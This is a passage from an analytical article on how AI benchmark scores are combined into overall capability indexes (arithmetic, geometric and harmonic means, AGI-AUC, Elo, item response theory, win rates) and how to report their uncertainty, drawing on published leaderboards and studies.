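Fourati also compares AGI-AUC with scores on benchmarks outside the ten domains. GPT-5 scores 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to its AGI-AUC of 24% than to its AGI Score. GPT-4 scores 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, which is close to its AGI-AUC of 7%. Fourati takes these results as evidence that AGI-AUC measures how well a model sustains competence across domains.

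Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC's visual puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 70. Its score of 18 on the puzzles could mean that they are harder than the AGI Score's reasoning tasks, or that the 70 is too generous. Neither explanation is relevant to how to combine the ten domains. The puzzles don't require hearing or a memory of last week, so GPT-5's zero in long-term storage, the main reason for its low AGI-AUC, can't explain its low score on them.

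Fourati also compares each model with a different benchmark. Benchmarks in 2025 varied so much in difficulty, even within mathematics, that an evaluator could find one with a score close to almost any total.

By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. Under Fourati's settings, a system with no long-term memory storage can't have an AGI-AUC above about 38%, so if Astra still scores zero in that domain, its AGI-AUC is at least 57 points below its ARC-AGI-2 score. An AGI-AUC of 95.8% would require an AGI Score at least that high, and therefore a score of 58 or more in every domain.

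The match in 2025 could at most have shown that AGI-AUC was in the same range as one hard reasoning test. A useful check would fix the range of exponents in advance and calculate totals for many models with very different profiles. It would then measure which totals best predict success on new tasks that need several of the ten abilities. Comparing only GPT-4 and GPT-5 is not enough, because the arithmetic mean also puts GPT-5 well ahead.

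## How published indexes combine scores, and when the ranking changes

Organisations that publish general indexes of AI capability have had to choose a rule for combining scores without experiments of this kind. The best-known indexes let high scores on some tests offset low scores on others, but their numbers mean quite different things.

### Nine tests and a weighted average

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers under the same conditions, calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted arithmetic mean. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists version 5.0.1 as current from November 2026. That version gives its four categories equal weight.

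| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, hard problems from CritPt v2 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

In several of these tests, a single failure can reduce a task's score to zero. On FrontierCode, a code change scores zero if it fails any blocking check. An AutomationBench-AA task scores zero if the model breaks any guardrail, however many objectives it completes. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks about long documents and 1,275 marking criteria, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 95% of the time, with independent failures, would pass about half of the tasks.

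The index is therefore strict within a task but lets a high score on one test, such as coding, offset a low score on another, such as science. Fourati's main calculation does the opposite, taking ordinary averages within each domain and penalizing gaps between domains. Strictness within a task is easier to defend, because a change that breaks a program is useless even if the rest of it is well written. A company that only wants help with code, however, loses little if the model is weak at physics.

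AA-Briefcase, which consists of office projects lasting several weeks, needs a conversion before it can go into an average. Artificial Analysis compares models' work in pairs and turns the results into an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum, so the company chose both:

score = (Elo - 500) / 2,000 × 100, limited to the range from 0 to 100

The scale gives GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, a fixed rating of 1,000, which becomes a score of 25. If the company had subtracted 300 instead of 500, that score would be 35. Every model's index value would be 1.5 points higher, except for models at the limits of the scale, and the ranking would stay the same. If the index used a geometric mean, the same change could alter the ranking.

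Scores on the index also depend on which problems Artificial Analysis keeps. It removed 30 of the 70 problems in the physics test CritPt v2, all of which seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solved those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full test but 50% on the remaining problems. Changes like this help to separate the strongest models, but they make totals from different versions of the index hard to compare, and Artificial Analysis introduced nine versions between January and November 2026.

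An index value is an upper bound on any stricter power mean of the same components with the same weights. A model's success rate on a user's tasks can exceed it, because those tasks may be much easier than the problems Artificial Analysis selected. The index also leaves out most of what a model can do with images, speech and languages other than English, which the company tests separately.

A stricter rule doesn't always lower the total by much. Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model designs, calculates category scores from the company's published results. Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general tests. The geometric mean of those four scores is 23.7 and the harmonic mean is 21.5. These are only 2.3 and 4.5 points below the total because no category score is close to zero, even though the best is about three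 times the worst.

Someone using a model for a particular kind of work may care more about the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, which weight each capability by how often the field's real tasks require it. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. Weighting scores this way is reasonable for estimating success on a mixture of tasks, but it still can't predict success on a task that needs all the capabilities at once.

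### A scale fitted to 41 benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from scores on 41 benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, rather than averaging percentages. It uses models that have taken more than one benchmark to compare the benchmarks, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common. This lets Epoch compare an old model with a new one after the old benchmarks have become too easy.

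The method is close to item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who answered different exam questions. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, give the standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The curve is S-shaped and passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty. Epoch AI fits a curve of this shape to each benchmark.

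Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", but each benchmark's curve converts it into an expected score. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of 141.96. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME contest and 19% on FrontierMath. If both benchmarks had a discrimination of 0.1 and their curves ran exactly through these two results, their difficulties would be about 129 and 156. A model with an ECI of 150 would then be expected to get 89% on the mock AIME and 34% on FrontierMath.

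The formula also shows how far a fitted scale lets strengths offset weaknesses. Write u_j = 1 if the model answers question j correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The ability that best fits the answers is the value of θ at which:

a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + … = a_1 P_1(θ) + a_2 P_2(θ) + …

The left side is a weighted sum of the model's answers, and the right side always rises with θ, so among models that answered the same questions, the one with the higher weighted sum gets the higher ability estimate. A right answer to one question can make up for a wrong answer to another, as in an arithmetic mean. This doesn't match the ECI exactly, because Epoch AI works with whole benchmarks and the models have taken different ones. But in this kind of fit, one complete failure doesn't pull down the whole score the way it does in a geometric mean.

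Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they fit one scale to six benchmarks than when they fit a separate scale to each. They wanted to track models during training rather than compare finished ones, so this is only weak evidence against the ECI. It does suggest that using a single ability to explain every score loses some information.

In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because Epoch AI chose both numbers, they don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. An ECI score also can't be an upper bound on a success rate, because it isn't a percentage and no point on the scale represents human ability or AGI.

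### From win rates to mean scores

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a testing framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, originally ranked models by mean win rate. A model's win rate on a test is the share of the other models that it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all the tests.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) recounts why HELM's developers adopted win rates and later moved away from them. HELM's tests used different metrics, and averaging numbers on different scales is hard to justify. Win rates avoid this problem by using only the order of the models. In 2025, however, the developers chose the mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, objecting that win rates depend on which models are compared and can change with tiny differences in score.

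In an invented example of the first problem, model A beats model B on two of three tests. Two weaker models, C and D, then join the leaderboard.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 50 | 70.0 | 67% | 67% |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 66.7 | 33% | 78% |
| C | 60 | 60 | 56 | 58.7 | | 44% |
| D | 58 | 58 | 54 | 56.7 | | 11% |

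Adding C and D puts B ahead of A, although A's and B's scores haven't changed. C and D finish below both A and B on the first two tests but between them on the third, so A's one loss to B counts much more against it. A has the higher mean score with or without C and D.

A mean win rate can't serve as a bound on competence, because a poor model wins often if its rivals are worse. Stanford CRFM also reports mean scores on HELM's Arabic leaderboard. The HELM framework entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

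### Four rules on 26 models

Changing the rule for combining uneven scores always changes the totals, but it may leave the models in the same order. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this on 26 models in *ATLAS*, which tests how well models handle long texts, from about 8,000 to a million tokens (pieces of words). Its three categories are basic operations such as finding a fact, applied tasks such as understanding code, and realistic exams at their original lengths.

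Huang and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the three category scores as the total so that a model can't get a high total by doing well in only one category. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54.0. (They give 50.6, which is a miscalculation.) Within each category they use arithmetic means, so a high score can still offset a low one. For example, on texts up to a million tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 98 at learning from examples in the prompt and 31 at answering questions, and both scores go into the average for applied tasks.

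Huang and colleagues then replaced the harmonic mean with three other rules and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical.

| Rule | Texts up to 128,000 tokens | Largest move | Texts up to a million tokens | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.998 | 2 places | 0.999 | 1 place |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.995 | 3 places | 0.997 | 1 place |
| Minimum | 0.945 | 7 places | 0.988 | 2 places |

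The rankings barely change unless models are ranked by their lowest category score. One reason is that the models differ so much in overall strength, with totals from 33.4 to 77.8 on the shorter texts. Another is that no model had a category score near zero on those texts. Each total is the harmonic mean of three category scores, which can't be more than three times the lowest, so even the last-placed model must have scored at least 11 in every category.

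A high correlation still doesn't settle who leads. With d as the change in a model's rank and n as the number of models, the usual formula is:

rank correlation = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² - 1))

If only the top two of 26 models swapped places, the squared changes in rank would add up to 2 and the rank correlation would be 0.9993. This is higher than the correlation for the arithmetic mean in either column, even though a different model would rank first.

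The choice of text lengths affected Huang and colleagues' ranking more than the method of combining scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 77.8 to 77.1 on texts up to 128,000 tokens, a smaller gap than the typical uncertainty in these scores. On texts up to a million tokens, Claude led by 70.5 to 68.5. Including the longer texts changed the positions of 20 of the 26 models, and GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth. ATLAS averages each model's scores over the range of lengths, and about half of that range lies between 512,000 and a million tokens, so the longest texts have a large influence on the average.

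The choice of tasks also changed the rankings. One model ranked 18th on the basic operations but 6th on the applied tasks, and leaving out the exams moved another from 24th to 18th.

Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) also found, in a smaller comparison titled *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, that the rule for combining results made little difference to the broad ranking. Their Italian model ranked above the other Italian models and below some of the strongest international ones whether they combined scores or ranks.

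These results are reassuring for someone choosing between models that differ clearly in strength. But they don't show how far a model is from human ability, because all 26 totals could fall by half and stay in the same order.

### One low score changes the order

Models with nearly equal averages are much easier to reorder. Fourati's second example uses the scores Google published in November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro and three other models on 17 benchmarks. He gives an AGI-AUC of 67% for Gemini 3 Pro. The other totals in the table come from applying each rule to the published scores with equal weights, counting a tie as half a win for the win rate.

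| Rule | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 71.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.2 |
| Geometric mean | 67.3 | 39.7 | 42.3 | 36.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 61.0 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| AGI-AUC | 67 | 37 | 40 | 33 |
| Mean win rate | 96 | 49 | 23 | 32 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads under every rule. It has the highest score on 16 of the 17 benchmarks and is one point behind Claude on the other, a coding test. If it had led there too, no power mean could have put another model first, whatever the weights.

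Claude's rank depends on how the scores are combined. It is third by the arithmetic mean, second by the geometric and harmonic means and by AGI-AUC, and last by win rate. GPT-5.1 scores higher than Claude on 13 benchmarks and lower on four, and leads by 1.7 points on the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, GPT-5.1's score drops by 18.5 points and Claude's by only 14.2, so Claude leads by 2.6 points. As p falls from 1 (the arithmetic mean) to 0 (the geometric mean), Claude overtakes GPT-5.1 at about 0.39.

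Most of the reversal comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a detailed computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude scored 36.2. The geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores, and Claude's score on this test is 10.3 times GPT-5.1's. The ratios on the 13 benchmarks where GPT-5.1 scores higher multiply to only about 6. Without ScreenSpot-Pro, GPT-5.1 leads on both means, by 61.7 to 57.8 on the arithmetic mean and by 46.2 to 42.7 on the geometric mean.

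Any score above about 10.3 on the test would have given GPT-5.1 the higher geometric mean, so a change in elicitation that added seven points on this one benchmark would undo the reversal. If a tool had raised GPT-5.1's score to Claude's 36.2, GPT-5.1 would have led by 45.5 to 42.3.

MathArena Apex, the set of very hard contest problems, has a smaller but stranger effect. Claude scored 1.6 and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0. The geometric mean gives this 0.6-point difference more influence than GPT-5.1's 14.5-point lead on a test of long texts (61.6 to Claude's 47.1), though the lead on long texts is probably more important.

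Win rates have the opposite weakness of ignoring the size of a gap. The four models scored between 90.1 and 93.4 on the common-sense test Global PIQA and between 3.5 and 72.7 on the screen-reading test ScreenSpot-Pro. On both tests, the best model has a win rate of 100% and the worst has 0%. Claude comes last by mean win rate partly because it often finishes just behind the others, and its big lead over GPT-5.1 on ScreenSpot-Pro counts no more than a narrow one would.

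Fourati writes that AGI-AUC gives a "more stable" ordering than the arithmetic mean. This pair of models is a counterexample, since a small change to one score would reverse their order on AGI-AUC as well. The stricter ranking would be right for a user whose work depends on a model reading screens. If a user never needs that, ScreenSpot-Pro should have no weight, and without it GPT-5.1 is ahead under both rules.

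### Training on the test to reach the top

A developer can change a ranking by training a model on test questions. Gordienko and colleagues worked out how many tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place under different rules for combining scores. They treat tests as voters and models as candidates, so training on a test is like bribing a voter. In their experiments, they assume that training on a test raises the model's score on it to 100% and doesn't change its other scores.

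Under the arithmetic mean, the developer should pick the tests with the most room for improvement until the gains cover the gap to the leader. In Google's table, GPT-5.1's scores total 232.3 points less than Gemini 3 Pro's. Full marks on MathArena Apex, ScreenSpot-Pro and ARC-AGI-2 would add 277.9 points to GPT-5.1's total, so three of the 17 tests are enough. Three are also enough under the geometric mean, so its penalty for uneven scores gives no extra protection here.

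Under mean win rate, GPT-5.1 would need to improve on eight tests to catch Gemini 3 Pro. It starts with 25 wins over the other three models, and Gemini 3 Pro has 49. Each test can add at most three wins, and a score just above the best rival's earns as many as a score of 100, so a developer can't make up the difference with very large gains on a few tests.

Gordienko and colleagues found the same pattern on two real leaderboards. One had 22 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and the other had 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the number of tests the median model would need. Pairwise majority means a model has to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tests.

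| Rule | MMLU, of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Developers are unlikely to cheat with the median model, however, because they have more to gain from one that is already close to the top. Gordienko and colleagues also counted the models that could reach first place by training on five tests or fewer. On MMLU, which had 22 models, that was 14% (three models) under the arithmetic mean and 5% (one model) under mean win rate. That one model must be the existing leader, which needs no extra training. On BIG-Bench Hard, mean win rate halved the share from 0.98% under the arithmetic mean to 0.49%, but pairwise majority lowered it to 0.33%, so mean win rate isn't the safest rule for models near the top.

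The paper also proves that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to cheat on under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since the researchers solved the problem exactly for both leaderboards. However, their assumptions favour the cheat, because leaked questions may raise a score only partly, and training on them can make a model worse at other things.

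Mean win rate counts a score only in relation to other models' scores, which helps it resist this kind of cheating but also lets its rankings shift when new models are added. Under pairwise majority, the order of any two models depends only on their own results, so adding another model can't change it. But pairwise majority can produce a cycle, in which A beats B on most tests, B beats C and C beats A. This didn't happen at the top of either leaderboard, because each had a clear winner.

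The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such problems are unavoidable for rules that use only each voter's ranking of the candidates. With three or more candidates, no such rule, except one that lets a single voter decide everything, can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and rank any two candidates without regard to the others. Gordienko and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Zhang and Hardt use Arrow's theorem to illustrate a trade-off between a benchmark's diversity and its sensitivity to changes that should not matter.

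If every test puts the models in the same order, all of these rules produce that order, and adding new models doesn't change how the existing ones rank against each other. But a single test would then have been enough to find the ranking. Tests that order the models differently provide more information about each model, but they also make the overall ranking depend more on the choice of rule. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.07 between understanding code and retrieving facts from long texts, so no single ranking of their 26 models could be close to the order on both.

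## How to report a total with its uncertainty

In Fourati's comparison of 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1's arithmetic mean was 1.7 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A lead that small might disappear with different questions, a different grader, another reasonable formula or an extra domain. An evaluator can estimate each of these effects, but no single plus-or-minus figure covers all of them.

### The error in each domain score

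The questions on a test are a sample of the ones its designers could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score. This is the typical distance between the score and the one that an unlimited supply of similar questions would produce. For a score s between 0 and 1 on n questions with right-or-wrong answers:

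SE = √(s(1 - s)/n)

A score of 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 76% to 84%. If the method works, such intervals contain the true score 95% of the time.

On short tests they don't. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores, and with 100 questions the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. A model that gets everything wrong has a standard error of zero by this formula, as if its score were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is:

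(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 - s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The table compares the Wilson interval with the usual one on a test of 20 questions, in per cent.

| Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 16 |
| 10 | 28 to 72 | 30 to 70 |
| 19 | 85 to 105 | 76 to 99 |

A model that fails all 20 tasks could still succeed at up to 16% of similar ones.

Both intervals assume that the questions are unrelated. The reading test DROP asks several questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands one passage can lose marks on all of them. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

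Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems made from templates. Over repeated draws of 100 problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the right score about half the time. The standard correction multiplies the standard error by:

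√(1 + (m - 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions from each source and ρ is the correlation between scores on questions from the same source. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.8 for ten variants per template. The 100 problems then give about as much precision as 13 unrelated ones.

A test with few sources can't provide a good estimate of its own ρ. When Qiu took 40 programming tasks from a single software repository and tried to estimate the uncertainty by resampling repositories, the intervals never contained the right score, because there was only one repository to resample. Taking ρ from other data worked much better. For the mathematics problems, a pilot on 15 other questions restored the intervals' coverage to between 93% and 98%. For the programming tasks, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new system.

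A model can also give different answers to the same question. Miller calculates that averaging six answers to each question cuts the standard error by a third if the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy. Treating the six answers as six separate questions would make the interval too narrow. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate clustered intervals from a table of results for each question.

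When two models answer the same questions, their errors partly cancel, because both tend to do badly on an unusually hard set. If r is the correlation between their scores, the standard error of the difference is:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² - 2 r SE_A SE_B)

Suppose each of the 17 scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude had a standard error of 4 points, as an 80% score on 100 questions would. The difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 1.4 points if the errors were unrelated, and about 1.0 if the two models' errors on the same benchmark had a correlation (r) of 0.5. Either way, the 95% interval around GPT-5.1's 1.7-point lead would include zero.

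Hand grading adds its own error. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two graders, subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement and divides the result by one minus the chance agreement, so the random graders would get a kappa of zero. For a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to release a system.

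On the AGI Score, a close call usually changes the total by one point. If 12 of the 47 marks were close calls, each decided independently and equally likely to go either way, the total would have a standard deviation of 0.5 × √12, or about 1.7 points. But a lenient grader might award the point in all 12 cases and a strict grader in none, which would put their totals 12 points apart.

### From domain errors to an error in the total

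A small change in the domain score s_i changes a power mean M by w_i (s_i/M)^(p - 1) times as much, where w_i is the domain's weight. If the domains' errors are independent, the standard error of the total follows from adding up the squared effects:

SE² = Σ w_i² (s_i/M)^(2(p - 1)) SE_i²

Suppose a model scores 80 in nine domains and 5 in the tenth, each with a standard error of 2 points.

| Rule | Total | Standard error | Share of the variance from the weak domain |
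|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 72.5 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 68.4 | 0.9 | 64% |
| Geometric mean | 60.6 | 2.5 | 97% |
| Harmonic mean | 32.0 | 8.2 | Over 99.9% |

The arithmetic mean of ten domain scores is more precise than any single score. The geometric mean is less precise than the individual scores, and the harmonic mean is four times less precise, because both depend heavily on the lowest score.

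An evaluator can use the formula to decide where more questions would help. Quadrupling the questions in the weak domain would halve that domain's standard error and reduce the geometric mean's from 2.5 to 1.3, while quadrupling them in all nine strong domains would only reduce the geometric mean's to 2.4. For an arithmetic total, the extra questions would help more in the strong domains, because there are nine of them.

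Errors that affect every domain don't average out. A software set-up that lowers the model's score by 2 points in all ten domains also lowers the arithmetic total by the full 2 points, over three times the standard error in the table. More questions wouldn't reduce this error, since the model would answer them in the same set-up.

The formula assumes that the total changes linearly with the scores near their measured values, which is inaccurate for small tests. If the score of 5 came from one correct answer in 20, its standard error would be 4.9 points, and the formula would give a 95% interval of -7 to 71 for the harmonic mean. Recalculating the harmonic mean at the Wilson limits for that score, 0.9% and 24%, gives an interval of about 8 to 65.

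Bowyer and colleagues faced this problem with the F1 score, a common measure of search results that is also a harmonic mean of two rates. They recommend simulation, in which the evaluator first assumes that every true score is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the test results and draws thousands of plausible sets of true scores. The evaluator calculates the total for each set, and the middle 95% of these totals is the interval. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while resampling the original data gave intervals that were too narrow.

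This method also handles zeros. Suppose GPT-5's zero in long-term memory storage had come from 20 failed tasks. Its true success rate would then probably lie between 0.1% and 16%, which puts the geometric mean between 31% and 51% if the other nine scores are exact. After 200 failures, the range would be 25% to 41%. The starting assumption serves the same purpose as a floor constant, but the result depends on how much testing produced the zero. Fourati's floor of one in a million is roughly the success rate this method would estimate after a million straight failures.

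### When noise looks like an uneven profile

Random error also lowers strict totals. Suppose a model's true accuracy is exactly 50% in each of ten domains. On a short test, it will score higher in some domains than others by luck, and any strict rule will count those differences as real. The table gives the average total over many repetitions of the test.

| Questions per domain | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
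|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 33 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 49.5 | 42 |

The geometric mean falls only slightly here, but the minimum falls by 17 points on the shorter test. An evaluator who used 20 questions per domain would typically report a minimum 9 points lower than one who tested the same model with 100.

Strict totals can fall much further when a true score is near zero, because the model may then score zero on a short test by bad luck.

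To check whether a gap between two averaging rules reflects uneven ability or only chance, the evaluator can simulate a model with the same true score in every domain, tested on the same number of questions. In the example with 20 questions, such a model would produce a geometric mean 1 point below the arithmetic mean, but a gap of 10 points would be strong evidence that the true scores differ across domains.

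Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) make a similar correction in *The Illusion of Robustness*, a study of how irrelevant text affects models. They tested eight models on questions from four benchmarks, with and without about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front, and ran each question 20 times per condition. GPT-4.1's average score on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro didn't change, but its success rates on individual questions moved by 6.5 points on average, some up and some down.

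Some of that movement would have happened without the made-up words, because a model's success rate varies from one batch of 20 attempts to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimated this variation by resampling the attempts without extra text and comparing them with each other. The variation came to 2.2 points, which leaves 4.3 for the made-up words. After a similar correction, the success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 20 points on average.

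Reynolds, whose work on a law firm's research memos came up earlier, uses these results to show how much individual questions can move while the average stays stable. Across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in the average was 0.7 points, and the median movement of individual questions was 6.8 points, including noise. When each of the 32 values is corrected for noise, their median is about 4 points, so individual questions still moved much more than the average, but by less than in the raw figures.

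Even the corrected movement does not measure errors that stay the same. In a constructed example, Reynolds has ten questions out of 100 that a system answers very badly both with and without the extra text. Every measure of change is zero, but the ten failures would matter just as much to a user.

### Changing the rule on purpose

A standard error describes how much a total would vary if someone repeated the test and used the same formula. Organisations that rank countries have long had to deal with uncertainty about the formula too. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises designers of such rankings to vary their choices and publish how the results change. *Chapter 14 Sensitivity analysis*, a guide to software for building these indexes, describes two steps. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the scores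 and ranks spread when the choices vary, and sensitivity analysis identifies which choices cause most of the spread.

For GPT-5, the table combines three exponents with two ways of weighting the sub-skills and two ways of grouping the memory domains. It uses Fourati's floor constant and the corrected working-memory score of 40. The merged rows replace memory storage and memory retrieval with their average, which counts as one of nine equally weighted domains.

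| Domains | Sub-skill weights | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, as published | Original | 57 | 49 | 15 |
| Ten, as published | Equal | 53 | 45 | 14 |
| Nine, memory merged | Original | 61 | 57 | 54 |
| Nine, memory merged | Equal | 57 | 52 | 48 |

The 12 totals run from 14 to 61. Changing the sub-skill weights moves the total by about 4 points on average. The exponent and the grouping matter far more, and the effect of each depends on the other. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers the total by about 40 points with ten domains and 8 with nine. An evaluator who started from the published score and changed one choice at a time would see the large effect of the exponent but think the grouping hardly mattered.

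The scales can vary too. A tougher standard that halved GPT-5's mathematics score would lower the first row to 52, 45 and 14.

The range from 14 to 61 depends entirely on which rules the evaluator includes, and adding the harmonic mean would lower the bottom to zero. The range isn't a confidence interval, and its midpoint has no special meaning. An evaluator should include only rules that someone could defend for the claim in question. Only the arithmetic mean fits a claim about tasks drawn evenly from the ten domains. If a claim refers to "general competence" without defining it, it is hard to rule out any of the 12 rules, which is a good reason to make the claim more precise.

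An evaluator who sees the totals before choosing a rule can find respectable reasons for whichever total looks best. Choosing the main rule and the alternatives before testing prevents most of this.

### Domains nobody has tested

When a domain has no score, evaluators usually average the others. With any power mean, that is the same as assuming that the model's score in the missing domain equals its average in the rest. Reporting a range avoids the assumption. If a model scores 80 in nine domains and the tenth could be anything from 0 to 100, the limits are:

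| Rule | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 72 | 82 |
| AGI-AUC | 29 | 82 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 82 |

The highest totals are almost the same under every rule because the scores behind them, one 100 and nine 80s, are fairly even. The lowest totals depend on how each rule treats a zero.

A rough test can narrow the range a lot. If a few dozen questions show that the model scores at least 20 in the missing domain, the geometric mean must be between 70 and 82. This raises its lower limit by 70 points, while the lower limit of the arithmetic mean rises by only 2. An evaluator who plans to publish a strict total should therefore give every domain at least a short test before doing more testing in the domains already covered.

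The same calculation works for abilities that a test suite leaves out by design. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills. If those became an eleventh domain with equal weight, GPT-5's arithmetic total would lie between 52 and 61.

### Three questions about general capability

All of these intervals describe uncertainty in the total, but they don't show whether the total measures general capability. Reynolds proposes settling three questions before claiming that it does. Do the components share a scale, so that adding them makes sense? Are the trade-offs the formula allows acceptable? Does the result extend to the tasks and conditions the claim covers?

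GPT-5's 57% does poorly on all three. A point for calculus and a point for rhythm each add 1% to the total, but nobody has shown that they represent equal amounts of ability. In a forecast about a month-long project, it makes little sense to let full marks in mathematics offset a missing long-term memory. Only two models have been scored, so there is little evidence about how the score relates to success on other tasks.

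Testing more domains doesn't show whether a system's ability is general. A system that can handle only short, self-contained questions of a familiar type would also be expected to do well in law, mathematics and coding. To find out whether a system is limited in this way, an evaluator has to change those conditions, for example by making the tasks longer.

Reynolds also warns against multiplying results from separate studies. The conclusion can be wrong even if each result is exact. Suppose that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant materials, and that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its memos. If the system fails to find an important case for one request in five, and the lawyers check only the citations they see, a fifth of the memos will have a serious gap, though the two percentages might make them seem almost certain to be sound.

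The alternative is to test the claim directly and decide in advance what would count against it. In Reynolds's constructed example, a firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of memos after review, and it samples 200 requests of each type. One defective memo in 200 gives an upper 95% limit of 2.35%, which supports the claim for that type of request. When the test is varied by mixing irrelevant cases into the search results, two memos are defective and the upper limit is 3.11%, so the firm treats that claim as unresolved. Another type of request produces 18 defects and a lower limit of 5.90%, so the firm rejects using the system for it. Averaging the two types of request would have hidden that the system was good enough for only one of them.

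### One number or none

Reynolds's examples are a strong argument against publishing a total at all. Readers can't recover the domain scores from a total, let alone the failures on individual questions that a firm might need to know about. Adding a standard error can make matters worse, because "57 ± 1" looks more trustworthy than "57" even though the ± 1 covers only sampling error. It leaves out the choice of formula, which can move GPT-5's total by 40 points.

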